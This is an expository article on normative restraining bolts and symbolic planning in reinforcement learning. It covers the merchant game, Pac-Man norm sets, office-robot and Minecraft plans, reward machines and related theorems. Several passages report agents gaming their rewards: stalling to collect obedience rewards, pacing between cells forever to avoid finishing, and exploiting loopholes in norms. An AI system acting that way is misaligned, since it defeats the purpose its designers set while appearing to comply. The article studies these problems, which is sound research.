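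In the calculation, the disobedient merchant loses only one payment, for the step on which it takes the wood. But an ordinary "always" formula stays false after a violation, so the merchant would lose all later payments as well, and the threshold would fall from 103.1 to about 22.0. Any r between 22 and 60 would then seem to work against a merchant that stalls until the end, which is the only kind of stalling the paper considers. But a merchant can also waste one turn and then obey, which earns it an extra payment and delays everything else it receives by one step. It gains from this once r exceeds about 21.6, so still no r makes the merchant both obey and keep moving.

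### Formulas that describe violations

Neufeld and colleagues call their solution a normative restraining bolt. It follows an idea that the logician Alan Ross Anderson published in 1958, which explains obligation through the sanction for failing to comply. Each norm has a violation specification, a formula that becomes true when the agent breaks the norm, and the bolt then subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward. On an empty road the car now gets no reward from the norm, so the norm gives it no reason to prolong the trip.

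The formulas depend on the type of norm. In the general forms below, β is the condition that triggers the norm, α is the required behaviour and δ is a deadline. The alarm example is an added illustration, and the others come from the merchant game.

| Type of norm | Example | Formula for the example | General form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate obligation or prohibition | Do not extract wood | F(tree ∧ extract) | F(β ∧ ¬α) |
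| Maintenance obligation | After an alarm, keep the door shut until the all-clear | F(alarm ∧ (¬clear U ¬shut)) | F(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) |
| Achievement obligation | After leaving home, reach the market before sunset | F(home ∧ (¬market U sunset)) | F(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) |
| Permission | Wood is allowed when carrying none | F(tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has_wood) | the prohibited act plus the exception |
| Duty that arises from a breach | When attacked in a dangerous area, unload the goods | F(danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload) | F(β ∧ ¬α), where β includes the breach |

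The maintenance formula becomes true if the door is open when the alarm rings or at any later step up to the all-clear. The achievement formula becomes true if the merchant has not been to the market by sunset. If the episode ends before sunset, the merchant has not broken the norm, wherever it is.

A permission works as an exception to a prohibition. Its formula gives a reward equal to the prohibition's penalty, so the two cancel out when the merchant takes wood while carrying none. Formulas can also include the agent's current action, such as *extract* or *unload*, because norms often concern an act regardless of its result.

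A formula that begins with "eventually" stays true once it has become true, so its automaton would never leave the accepting state. The bolt would then either keep penalizing the agent after it had stopped misbehaving or, if it penalized only once, let the agent repeat the violation without penalty. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each penalty. For immediate and achievement obligations, it returns to its starting state. For maintenance obligations, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, because the obligation still applies. For example, if the door opens after the alarm, the reset automaton still records the alarm, so the bolt penalizes the agent for every further step with the door open.

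This reset rule fails if the door is already open when a brief alarm rings. The state before the violation is then the starting state, so the automaton returns there and loses the information that the alarm rang. The agent receives only one penalty and can leave the door open.

Each norm needs its own penalty because some duties arise only when another norm is broken. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose a single formula required the merchant never to enter a dangerous area and to unload its goods if attacked in one. Entering the area would make the whole formula false, so the merchant would gain nothing by unloading afterwards. With separate formulas, it receives one penalty for entering and another for keeping its goods when attacked.

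In 2024 the researchers set these penalties by trial and error, at 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for not unloading. They also made the merchant keep moving towards the market, which forced it through one dangerous area. After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant unloaded its goods there and then avoided a second dangerous area, although the route through it offered more resources. Without the reset, it would have had no reason to avoid the second area. With a penalty of 100 for taking wood and a matching reward for the exception, it took wood exactly once. With a penalty of 50 for missing the sunset deadline, it chose a shorter and less profitable route.

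### Computing the penalties from a ranking

Users are more likely to know which norm matters most than how many points to deduct for each violation. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan let the user rank the norms, and a program computes the penalties. They call the result an ordered normative restraining bolt. The paper won a distinguished paper award at IJCAI, a major AI conference.

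In multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), the agent receives a separate reward for each objective. Here the original task is one objective, and each norm is another, with a reward of −1 for every violation. The agent keeps a table of Q-values for each objective. To choose an action, it multiplies each norm's Q-values by that norm's penalty, adds the task's Q-values, and takes the action with the highest total.

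The ranking is strict, or lexicographic. The program first selects the policies with the fewest expected violations of the top norm, then narrows these to the ones with the fewest expected violations of the next norm, and so on. The task comes last, so the program never accepts an avoidable violation to increase profit.

The program then has to find penalties under which an ordinary reward-maximizing agent will learn the selected policy. It uses convex hull value iteration (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008). Ordinary value iteration repeatedly recomputes each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. The convex hull version does this with sets of points instead of single numbers. Each point gives a policy's expected violations of each norm and its expected task reward. The algorithm keeps the points that are best for at least one choice of penalties.

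Linear programming, a standard method for minimizing a sum under linear conditions, then finds the smallest total penalty that makes the wanted policy better than every other one by some margin ε. A simplified example without discounting shows how this works. Suppose the merchant must reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, must avoid dangerous areas. It has three options:

| Option | Missed deadlines | Dangerous areas entered | Earnings |
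|---|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| Long route | 0 | 2 | 80 |

The short route ranks highest because it meets the deadline with the fewest dangerous areas. Let r₁ be the penalty for missing the deadline, r₂ the penalty for entering a dangerous area, and ε = 1 the margin by which the short route must win. It beats the long route if 30 − r₂ ≥ 80 − 2r₂ + 1, so r₂ must be at least 51. It beats staying home if 30 − r₂ ≥ −r₁ + 1, so r₁ must be at least r₂ − 29. The smallest penalties are therefore 22 for missing the deadline and 51 for entering a dangerous area.

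The more important norm, going to the market, has the smaller penalty because the merchant already has a reason to go there, whereas it can earn more by entering dangerous areas. The size of a penalty therefore reflects how much it takes to change the agent's behaviour, and ranking the norms by penalty could reverse their order of importance.

### What the theorems guarantee

For norms that do not conflict, Neufeld and colleagues prove that if every state offers an action that is best for all the norms at once, some policy is best for every norm and minimizes the expected discounted number of violations of each. For norms that conflict, they prove that for any strict ranking, some policy satisfies it in the sense described above, and that any policy that is optimal under the computed penalties does so.

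The minimum number of violations can be above zero, as it is when a merchant can reach the market only by crossing a dangerous area. The guarantee also applies only to an optimal policy, which training may not find.

Discounting also makes later violations count less. With γ = 0.9, a violation on the first step counts as 1, while two violations on the eleventh and twelfth steps count as 0.35 + 0.31 = 0.66, so the theorems' measure treats an agent with those two late violations as more compliant than one with a single violation at the start. A user who cares about the plain number of violations would need a discount factor very close to 1.

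### The merchant with computed penalties

The 2025 experiments used the merchant game again. In the first case, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, with lower priority, avoid dangerous areas. The program computed penalties of 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the higher-priority norm again had the smaller penalty. The trained merchant crossed the one dangerous area it could not avoid, then stayed out of another that would have led to more resources.

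When the only norm was to avoid dangerous areas, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. Penalties remove the reward for stalling, but an agent may still stall if every way of doing its task breaks a norm.

The second case used the same norms as the 2024 experiment, which required the merchant to avoid dangerous areas and to unload its goods when attacked in one. The computed penalties were 2.9 and 67.7, lower than the 5 and 120 the researchers had earlier set by hand, and the merchant behaved as before.

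The third case tested a change of norms after training. Extracting wood carried a penalty of 88.1. After 15 steps, a permission to take wood when carrying none came into force, with a matching reward. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second once the permission applied, and then took no more. The separate tables of Q-values allow such changes, since a user can suspend a norm by setting its penalty to zero. This may require solving the linear program again, but not repeating the convex hull computation. However, the remaining tables describe the policy the agent learned with the norm in force, so its new choices may not be the best for the remaining norms.

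The main drawback is the amount of computation needed to find the penalties. For the two norms in the first case, computing them took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and up to 256 GB of memory. In the worst case, the number of policies to compare is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. For the office robot with 108 cells and four actions, that is 4¹⁰⁸, or about 10⁶⁵, before adding the automata. Value iteration also requires the environment's transition probabilities, so the designer needs a model of the environment to compute the penalties, although the agent can then learn without one.

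### The car that never leaves the garage

In a larger or less predictable world, strict priority can also require the wrong behaviour. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, give the example of a self-driving car whose highest-ranked norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so under a strict ranking the car must stay parked, even if the risk is one in a billion, and regardless of any lower-ranked norm or passenger's request.

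Strict priority had been in use at TU Wien for some time. Schiehl (2023) trained agents to play the video game Pac-Man by first minimizing the penalties for violating norms and only then pursuing the game's own goals. The 2026 paper replaces the strict order with a score for whole policies:

ζ = (average return ÷ highest possible return) + Σ b^w(i) · fᵢ

Here fᵢ measures compliance with norm i, from 0 if the agent breaks the norm as often as possible to 1 if it never breaks it. The rank w(i) is higher for more important norms, and two norms may share a rank. The user chooses b. A large enough b restores the strict order, while a b near 1 gives all norms and the task similar weight.

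The researchers used b = 10, so a norm of rank 2 has a weight of 100 and a norm of rank 1 has a weight of 10. Improving compliance with the rank-2 norm by one percentage point then counts as much as improving compliance with the rank-1 norm by ten points, or raising the return from zero to the highest possible value. Higher-ranked norms still count for much more, but a large gain on a lower norm can now outweigh a small loss on a higher one.

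With this flexibility, the user loses the 2025 guarantee that the agent will never sacrifice a higher norm for a lower one. The user must also accept an exchange rate between violations, which depends on b and on the maximum number of violations assumed for each norm. For the car, someone has to decide how many completed trips are worth one collision. A strict ranking makes this decision unnecessary because it treats every collision as worse than any number of missed trips.

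### Pac-Man under six sets of norms

The 2026 experiments used a 5-by-18-cell Pac-Man maze with 55 food pellets and two randomly wandering ghosts, one blue and one orange. Pac-Man earns 10 points per food pellet and 500 for eating them all, and loses 1 point per step. If a ghost catches Pac-Man, he loses 500 points and the game ends. Two power pellets each make the ghosts harmless for a while, during which Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. The highest possible score is 1,795.

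Four norms, in different combinations, made up the six sets:

- *Vegan* forbids eating ghosts.
- A permission allows eating the blue ghost. With *vegan*, it forms the set VEGETARIAN.
- *Hungry* requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.
- *Penalty* requires Pac-Man to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost.

The *vegan* and *hungry* norms conflict directly, and the researchers ranked *hungry* higher. Under both norms, Pac-Man does best by eating one ghost early and then no more.

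The agents learned with neural networks instead of tables. In most experiments they received 83 numbers describing the game, such as the positions of the ghosts and the nearest food, along with the states of the automata. The experiments compared two common learning algorithms. A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates Q-values with a neural network. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, directly adjusts the probabilities of the actions and limits how much they change at each update. Because standard software for such agents supports only one reward, the bolt again subtracted its penalties from the game's points.

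Convex hull value iteration was infeasible for a game of this size, so the researchers searched for penalties by experiment. They used an optimization program to test 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000 for each set of norms. For each combination, they trained five agents, had each play 1,000 games, and computed ζ from the results. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so a full search with training runs of that length needs around 2,500 core-hours.

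The search also worked in the merchant game, where its penalties differed from the 2025 algorithm's but the agent learned the same policy. Unlike the 2025 algorithm, it doesn't need a model of the environment. It isn't designed to find the smallest penalties that work, and for VEGAN it produced a penalty of 1,637 per ghost, about eight times what a ghost is worth in the game.

To avoid reporting agents that did well in the search by luck, the researchers trained 20 new agents for each combination of norms and algorithm for the final results. Each agent played 10,000 games. All figures are averages. "Forbidden ghosts" counts only the ghosts that the set of norms forbids, or all ghosts for agents without norms.

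| Norms | Algorithm | *Hungry* violations per game | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 0.65 | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| VEGAN | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| VEGAN | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| VEGETARIAN | DQN | – | 0.05 | 90% | 1,214 |
| VEGETARIAN | PPO | – | 0.02 | 88% | 963 |
| HUNGRY | DQN | 0.12 | – | 82% | 1,438 |
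| HUNGRY | PPO | 0.06 | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| HUNGRYVEGAN | DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
| HUNGRYVEGAN | PPO | 0.04 | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| HUNGRYVEGETARIAN | DQN | 0.17 | 0.21 | 89% | 1,223 |
| HUNGRYVEGETARIAN | PPO | 0.05 | 0.40 | 86% | 1,194 |
| HUNGRYPENALTYVEGAN | DQN | 0.12 | 0.86 | 77% | 856 |
| HUNGRYPENALTYVEGAN | PPO | 0.03 | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |

The simple prohibition, VEGAN, worked very well. Under it, DQN agents ate about one ghost per 112 games, compared with 3.7 per game without norms. Their score fell from 1,490 to 869, but a player who eats no ghosts cannot score more than 995. They also won more often than the agents without norms, so their score fell because they gave up the points for eating ghosts, not because they played worse.

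DQN agents made full use of the permission to eat blue ghosts under VEGETARIAN, eating 1.9 per game. PPO agents ate only 0.7, about 60% fewer than without any norms. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that PPO has more trouble using its input features to tell the ghosts apart. The PPO agents broke the norm less often than the DQN agents but also gave up points they were free to take, a loss that a count of violations alone would not show.

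### When two norms conflict

Under HUNGRYVEGAN, PPO agents learned the intended compromise. They ate 1.03 ghosts per game on average and broke *hungry* in only 4% of games. Some of their violations were needless. They ate more than one ghost in 5.6% of games, and in 1.6% of games they ate a ghost after they had already broken *hungry*.

DQN agents broke *hungry* in 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%. In about half of their games, then, they complied with both norms, neither eating a ghost nor breaking *hungry*. An agent breaks *hungry* only by reaching 100 points without having eaten a ghost, so the agents presumably never reached 100 points in those games. The low win rate of 18% supports this, because an agent that stays below 100 points has to leave most of the food.

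*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) uses the term norm avoidance for cases in which an agent formally follows a norm but defeats its purpose through a loophole. The thesis gives the example of people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they could go outside. Permissions can create such loopholes too. A merchant that may take wood only when it carries none could drop its wood and take more. The merchant game happens to discourage this by penalizing the merchant for unloading goods anywhere but the market.

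The choice of penalties may also partly explain the DQN result. The researchers searched for the HUNGRYVEGAN penalties with PPO and then gave the DQN agents the same ones. When they added the duty to stand still after eating a ghost and searched for new penalties, the DQN agents won 77% of games and broke *hungry* in only 12%. An extra duty should not make the game easier, so the new penalties or the changed learning signal probably helped. The duty was easy to learn. PPO agents violated it about three times per 1,000 games, and DQN agents never did.

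The results for HUNGRYVEGETARIAN are another reason to be careful about the search, because 100 trials were evidently not enough to be sure of finding the best penalties. When the researchers tested an alternative set of penalties, DQN agents broke *hungry* in 8% of games instead of 17% and ate 0.05 forbidden ghosts per game instead of 0.21.

The experiments used the same set of norms to test different values of b. With larger values, the selected penalties made agents follow *hungry* slightly more often but eat many more orange ghosts. This is a milder form of the parked car problem, because a small improvement on the higher norm outweighs a large loss on the lower one.

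### Learning from images, and other methods

Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on images of the game. These agents followed VEGAN even more closely, eating about one ghost per 1,000 games. Under VEGETARIAN they ate 0.10 forbidden ghosts per game, twice as many as agents with the 83 features, because the blue and orange ghosts both turn pale when they become edible. Under HUNGRY they won only 65% of games, although the best of them matched the agents trained on features. Training failed for the combinations of *hungry* and *vegan*. The penalty for not having eaten a ghost is applied only at 100 points, and the researchers explain that agents struggle to connect it to the earlier choice when eating a ghost also brings an immediate penalty.

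Even these agents did not have to recognize events from the images, because the game supplied the correct propositions to the bolt and the agents received the resulting automaton states along with the images.

Two earlier methods, Policy Fixes and OFTEN-DEEPRL, correct an agent's behaviour by planning with an abstract model of the game. Under VEGAN, their agents ate 0.19 and 0.06 ghosts per game, many more than agents with a bolt. Under VEGETARIAN, the bolt's advantage mostly disappeared. The earlier methods had 0.05 and 0.03 violations per game, compared with 0.05 for DQN and 0.02 for PPO. The bolt needed more training steps, but it doesn't require an abstract model and, unlike the other two methods, can express deadlines.

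All these bolts allow exceptions only where someone has written them into the norms. In *Built to Behave*, a TU Wien thesis, Tulcan (2026) points out that a set of norms may not cover every circumstance that calls for a violation. The thesis proposes a value-based version of the ordered bolt, which treats norms as products of human values and lets the agent break a norm when the values behind it justify the violation. The designer then has to represent those values as well as the norms.

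## Symbolic plans as instructions: the office and Minecraft experiments

Norms restrict how an agent does its task, but someone still has to define the task. For the merchant and Pac-Man, this meant assigning points to events, and a different task would have needed different points. Illanes and colleagues wanted to let users set new tasks without programming rewards, which they call taskable reinforcement learning. The user lists the propositions that should be true or false at the end, and a program derives the rewards. A planner then uses a symbolic model of the environment to split the task into subtasks, and the agent learns each subtask by trial and error.

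### From a goal to a choice of subtasks

In their version of the office, the robot can fetch coffee and mail, deliver them to the office, and visit four other locations, A to D. The designer supplies 14 propositions, such as *have-coffee*, *delivered-mail* and *at-office*, and nine planning actions. A user who wants coffee and mail lists *delivered-coffee* and *delivered-mail* as the goal. The task ends in the first state where both are true, and the robot may receive a goal reward in addition to its ordinary rewards.

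The planner might return the plan *get-coffee*, *get-mail*, *deliver-coffee*, *deliver-mail*. Each planning action has an option, and the designer specifies when the option ends. The option for *deliver-coffee* ends when *at-office* is true. This condition doesn't need to include coffee because the robot automatically hands over whatever it is carrying when it reaches the office. The actions *deliver-mail* and *visit-office* can therefore share this option, so the robot learns the way to the office only once.

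The simplest method runs the options in the order of the plan. The robot fetches the coffee, then the mail, and walks to the office, where it delivers both. The last option ends immediately because the robot is already at the office.

Fetching items in a fixed order can waste steps. Suppose the robot starts 2 steps from the mail and 7 from the coffee, the mail and coffee are 6 steps apart, and the office is 5 steps from the mail and 4 from the coffee. Bringing both to the office takes 7 + 6 + 5 = 18 steps if the robot fetches the coffee first, but 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 if it fetches the mail first.

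Illanes and colleagues therefore relax the plan into a partial-order plan, which keeps only the necessary constraints. Here, *get-coffee* must come before *deliver-coffee*, and *get-mail* before *deliver-mail*. Six orders of the four actions satisfy this. A higher-level policy, the meta-controller, chooses the next option from those the plan allows, based on the full state, including the robot's position. It learns by a form of Q-learning that treats a whole option as one action. If option o starts in state s and ends in s′ after k moves with rewards r₁ to rₖ, the entry q(s, o) moves towards

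r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ max q(s′, o′)

where the maximum runs over the options available next. With γ = 1 and a penalty of 1 per step, the entries at the start of the example approach −12 for *get-mail* and −18 for *get-coffee*, so the robot learns to fetch the mail first.

The robot updates all its options, including the inactive ones, with every move, so on its way to the coffee it also learns about the route to the mail. When the user sets a new task, the robot keeps its options and relearns only how to choose between them.

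### Monitoring the plan by regression

The robot may do things that the plan does not mention. It might walk over the mail while fetching the coffee, or pass through the office with the coffee while going to get the mail. Each time the robot chooses an option, execution monitoring checks which part of the plan is still necessary.

The check relies on regression, which works backwards from the goal. For each action, it takes the facts that must be true afterwards, removes those that the action makes true, and adds the action's preconditions. For the coffee and mail plan, this gives:

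| Rest of the plan | What must be true now |
|---|---|
| nothing | *delivered-coffee*, *delivered-mail* |
| *deliver-mail* | *delivered-coffee*, *have-mail* |
| *deliver-coffee*, *deliver-mail* | *have-coffee*, *have-mail* |
| *get-mail*, *deliver-coffee*, *deliver-mail* | *have-coffee* |
| the whole plan | no condition |

The monitor picks the shortest remainder whose condition is met. A robot that picked up the mail on its way to the coffee has both items, so it skips *get-mail*. A robot that delivered its coffee early and now has the mail only needs to run *deliver-mail*. For partial-order plans, the monitor accounts for every order the plan allows without listing them all.

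### When the best policy reaches the goal

The user wants the goal, but the agent maximizes reward. Illanes and colleagues identify three combinations of settings for which the two coincide, at least as far as the environment allows:

| Ordinary rewards | Discount factor | Goal reward | Best policy according to the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| always negative | γ = 1 | 0 | certain to reach the goal, at the lowest expected cost (Theorem 1) |
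| zero | γ < 1 | 1 | certain to reach the goal, in the fewest expected steps (Theorem 2) |
| zero | γ = 1 | 1 | highest probability of reaching the goal (Theorem 3) |

The first two theorems assume that some policy is certain to reach the goal eventually from every state. The argument for Theorem 1 is that a policy with any chance of never reaching the goal could accumulate penalties forever, so its expected return would be negative infinity. Theorem 3 also covers environments where the agent can get stuck, but its settings don't reward speed. A policy that takes a thousand steps to reach the goal earns the same reward as a direct one.

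The claim about steps in Theorem 2 is wrong when outcomes are random. Suppose a robot's first move takes it to a junction. From there, a corridor leads to the goal in 10 more steps, while a lift takes 1 or 21 steps with equal probability, averaging 11. With γ = 0.9, the corridor is worth 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 at the start of the episode, and the lift is worth (0.9 + 0.9²¹)/2 = 0.505. The best policy therefore takes the lift, although the corridor needs fewer steps on average.

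Discounting favours the lift because arriving 10 steps early gains more than arriving 10 steps late loses. The proof sketch doesn't account for this and treats the claim as following directly from discounting. The claim does hold in a deterministic world, because each policy takes a fixed number of steps from a given start and γⁿ shrinks as n grows. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the problem. With γ = 0.99, the corridor is worth 0.904 and the lift 0.900, so the best policy takes the corridor.

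The other half of Theorem 2, the guarantee of reaching the goal, still holds in any environment with finitely many states. If the robot can reach the goal from every state, then every state has a value above zero under the best policy, so this policy cannot lead the robot to a state from which it never reaches the goal. In *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning (Abridged)*, a workshop version from later in 2020, Illanes and colleagues repeat this guarantee but leave out the claim about steps.

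They also warn about settings the table doesn't cover. If the ordinary rewards can be positive, the agent may keep collecting them instead of finishing, much as the merchant stalled when a bolt rewarded it for obedience. Combining penalties with discounting can also keep the agent from finishing. Suppose the robot has to step on a decoration, for a penalty of 10, and can then reach the goal with one more step, for a penalty of 1. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted penalty is 10 + 0.9 = 10.9. Walking back and forth between two free cells forever gives a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the robot will do that instead. The same can happen without discounting if episodes have a fixed length, because the robot can wait for the end.

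### When a symbolic model is consistent with the environment

When an agent acts through options, the options must also produce the results the plan relies on. Illanes and colleagues call a symbolic model consistent with the environment if its predictions hold for every planning action. When the agent starts in any state that meets the action's preconditions and follows any optimal policy for the action's option, the option must be certain to end, and the propositions that are then true must be exactly the ones the model predicts. Propositions the action does not mention must not change.

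Consistency is hard to check because it depends on optimal policies, which nobody knows before training. The designer would have to work out the best route from every possible starting state and notice everything that happens along the way. Illanes and colleagues call this non-trivial and assume consistency only in their proofs.

The office example fails the strict test because the listed effects of *deliver-coffee* leave out two changes that can happen in the environment. The robot's first trip to the office makes *visited-office* true, and if the robot is carrying mail, it delivers that too.

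These extra effects do no harm if the user wants both items delivered. But suppose the user wants the mail delivered and the robot to end up holding coffee. According to the model, the robot could achieve this by fetching both and then running *deliver-mail*, but that would also hand over the coffee. A plan with this fixed order would fail, whereas a partial-order plan would let the robot learn to fetch the coffee last.

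With a consistent model, a valid plan and settings from the table, Theorem 4 guarantees that the best policy each method can learn is certain to reach the goal. Theorem 5 then ranks the methods by the value of that policy:

Q-learning ≥ free choice of options ≥ partial-order plan ≥ fixed-order plan

Each method allows only some of the behaviour that the previous one allows, so its best policy can be no better than the previous method's best. The ranking applies to the end of training, not to how long training takes. It also leaves out monitored plans, which can turn out better than a free choice of options or worse than a fixed order.

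### Results in the office

The agents trained on four tasks in turn, with 5 million steps for each. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers paused training and tested the current policy from ten fixed starting states. The results for the last office task were:

| Method | Training steps on this task | Length of final paths |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-order plan | 70,000 | about 10 steps above the optimum |
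| Free choice of options (ordinary hierarchical learning) | 1,800,000 to match the partial-order plan | about 5 steps above the optimum, not yet stable after 5,000,000 |
| Q-learning | 3,850,000 | optimal |

The final path lengths follow the ranking in Theorem 5. One likely reason for the extra steps is that each option minimizes only its own number of steps. The office has more than one coffee machine, and the *get-coffee* option goes to the nearest one even if another is on the way to the next destination.

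The agent with a plan learned about 26 times as fast as the agent that chose freely among options. This comparison is fair, since both started with options learned in the first three tasks. Q-learning had to learn each task from scratch, while the agent with a plan had already trained its options for 15 million steps. The 55-fold advantage over Q-learning therefore applies to learning one more task in a familiar building and is a poor measure of the total amount of training.

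### Minecraft and the accidental planks

The second environment is a Minecraft grid world, in which the agent collects raw materials and combines them at workshops. To get a gem, for instance, it must first make a pickaxe from wood and iron. Illanes and colleagues state that the symbolic model is not strictly consistent with the environment. If the agent carries wood across a tool bench, the wood turns into a plank, even if the agent needs it for something else.

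The fixed-order plan still produced reasonable results after very little training. The partial-order plan lost its advantage and did no better than letting the agent choose options freely. Monitoring significantly improved the partial-order plan's results, but the agent still did not converge to high-quality policies.

Monitoring can help an agent recover from an accident, and a partial-order plan can save it from repeating steps. Suppose a bridge needs wood and iron, and the plan is to get wood, get iron and build. On its way to the iron, the agent crosses a tool bench and loses its wood. Without monitoring, it would go on to the building site without wood. A monitor for the fixed order finds that both shorter remainders of the plan require wood, so it restarts the whole plan and sends the agent for more iron too. A monitor for the partial-order plan also checks the order with iron first,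 where the remainder "get wood, build" requires only iron, so the agent just fetches more wood. But the monitor can't prevent the accident, and the agent may cross the bench again.

Partial-order plans had done better in an earlier Minecraft experiment, reported in the 2019 workshop paper *Leveraging Symbolic Planning Models in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Illanes and colleagues first trained the options on small tasks. With the same amount of further training, agents with partial-order plans came within about 3 steps of the best known solutions, compared with 12 for agents with fixed-order plans and at least 35 for agents that chose options freely.

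The pretraining may explain part of the difference. The rewards also differed, because the 2019 method converted each plan into a reward machine that gave a reward of 1 for completing the planned events. The machine for the fixed coffee and mail plan has five states, and the one for the partial-order plan has nine, one for each set of actions the robot could have completed. Unlike the 2020 method, the 2019 method does not need the environment's state to include the coffee. However, the machine never removes a completed action, so if the wood later turned into a plank by accident, it would still count as collected and the agent's score would not drop.

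### Facts to ignore and facts to preserve

The 2020 method gives every option the full state, although a robot fetching mail does not need to know whether it has visited location A. In *RePReL* (2021), Kokel, Manoharan and colleagues let each subtask ignore irrelevant facts. The designer states which facts can influence which others during a subtask. In a taxi game, for example, whether a passenger gets in depends on the locations of the taxi and that passenger. A program traces these influences back from the reward and drops everything else, such as the other passengers and the destination. Kokel and colleagues prove that if these statements are correct and a fixed number of tracing steps finds all the relevant facts, the best policy for the smaller state is as good as the best policy for the full one.

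They compared their method with the fixed-order version of the 2020 method. In the office, their robot needed fewer than 10,000 steps to learn the best way to deliver mail, while the older method had not found it after 30,000. In the taxi game, an agent that had practised with one passenger could serve two or three with no further training, because the same pick-up policy works for every passenger. In return, the designer has to supply more knowledge, and an incorrect statement could hide a fact that the agent needs.

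The planks pose the opposite problem, because the agent has to pay attention to something it is not trying to change. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with AI Planning Models*, Lee, Katz and colleagues (2022) train each option to leave other facts alone. At every step, the option receives a penalty for not having finished, plus a penalty for each fact that now differs from the start but should have been left unchanged by the planning action. An option for fetching iron could then learn to carry wood around the tool bench, if the extra steps add less penalty than going through it would.

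Lee and colleagues prove that if the options never change such facts, the plan and the environment correspond step by step. The penalties discourage such changes but cannot rule them out. The penalties also apply to helpful side effects, so the office robot would lose reward for delivering the mail along with the coffee.

Lee and colleagues also criticise the 2020 method's hand-written ending conditions for making it hard to apply to new tasks. They derive these conditions from the preconditions and effects of each planning action, and their agent replans whenever it has to choose an option. They tested the agent in grid worlds with keys, locked doors and up to nine rooms. In the tasks with four and nine rooms, their planner combined with PPO was the only method that learned consistently. The same planner combined with a variant of DQN made no notable progress even on the simplest task, a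 single locked door, so success depended on the learning algorithm as well as the planner.

### Plans from a model with mistakes

Penalties for side effects only help if the model is otherwise right. *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity* (Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) studies models that omit facts or contain false ones. In its main example, a household robot has to pick up a red key, recharge its battery and open a red door to reach a room. The user has forgotten that the house contains several keys, does not know that the battery runs down, and believes that the door stays open after the robot goes through, when in fact it closes. An agent that follows the plan would train an option that ends when the robot is in the room and the door is open. This never happens, so the option never ends.

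Guan and colleagues require much less than consistency from a model. Its goal propositions must never be true outside real goal states, and in at least one successful run, the facts must become true in the same order as in one of the model's plans. None of the planning actions has to work as described. A program extracts the landmarks, which are facts that must become true in every plan, such as holding a key and having the door open.

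The agent learns several options for each landmark, with a reward that encourages them to end in different states. One might open the door with an empty battery and another after recharging. A higher-level policy learns which sequence of options leads to the goal. When an option z reaches its landmark in state s, it receives

1 + α log p(z | s)

where p(z | s) is the probability that z was the option in use, given that the run ended in s. If two options always end in the same state, p is 1/2 and its logarithm is −0.69. If they end in different states, p is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so each option earns the full reward. Guan and colleagues keep α small enough that reaching the landmark always brings a positive reward.

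Their agent solved tasks in the household, a Minecraft-like world and a Mario game with high success rates, while all the baselines failed, including one that followed plans in the style of Illanes and colleagues. The researchers chose model errors that direct plan-following cannot overcome, so the experiments show that such errors can make it fail, but not how often users make them. The agent also does not correct the model, so the planner will make the same mistakes on the next task. The agent has to try different ways of opening the door before it discovers that it must recharge.

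### Repairing the model from experience

A model can also become wrong when the world changes. *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (Lorang, Lu and Scheutz, 2025) lets a robot repair its model. Suppose *reach(table)* fails because someone has closed a door. The robot stops assuming it can reach the table and starts to explore, with extra reward for outcomes it failed to predict. Once it has reached the table through the open door, it can add *open(door)* as a precondition of *reach(table)*.

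Meanwhile, the robot generalises from what it has seen, so after picking up an apple, it may predict that it can also pick up an orange. The planner uses these predictions to make plans, and a program converts the plans into reward machines that guide training. If the rewards do not improve, the program raises the penalty on the actions in the current plan, which makes the planner more likely to choose a different one. In simulated robot manipulation, this approach learned faster than earlier combinations of planning and reinforcement learning.

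The conversion into formulas needs care. For a plan to turn on a light, pick up an object and put it down, the paper gives a formula equivalent to

F light ∧ X F picked ∧ X F (placed ∧ ¬picked)

A robot that turns on the light last also satisfies this formula. Nesting the operators, as in F(light ∧ X F(picked ∧ X F(placed ∧ ¬picked))), would require the three events in order.

Learning preconditions from examples has a similar pitfall. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) uses a standard rule that treats every fact that was true before all successful attempts as a precondition. If a robot has only fetched coffee with the lights on, the rule makes having the lights on a precondition. More varied examples would remove the error.

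In *SCALAR*, Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to draft planning actions from the manual of Craftax, a Minecraft-like survival game. They repair this planning model while the agent trains in the game. Such drafts often need correction. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), for example, planning models written by a language model solved 46.2% of tasks at first and 70.8% after up to five repairs guided by a planner's error messages.

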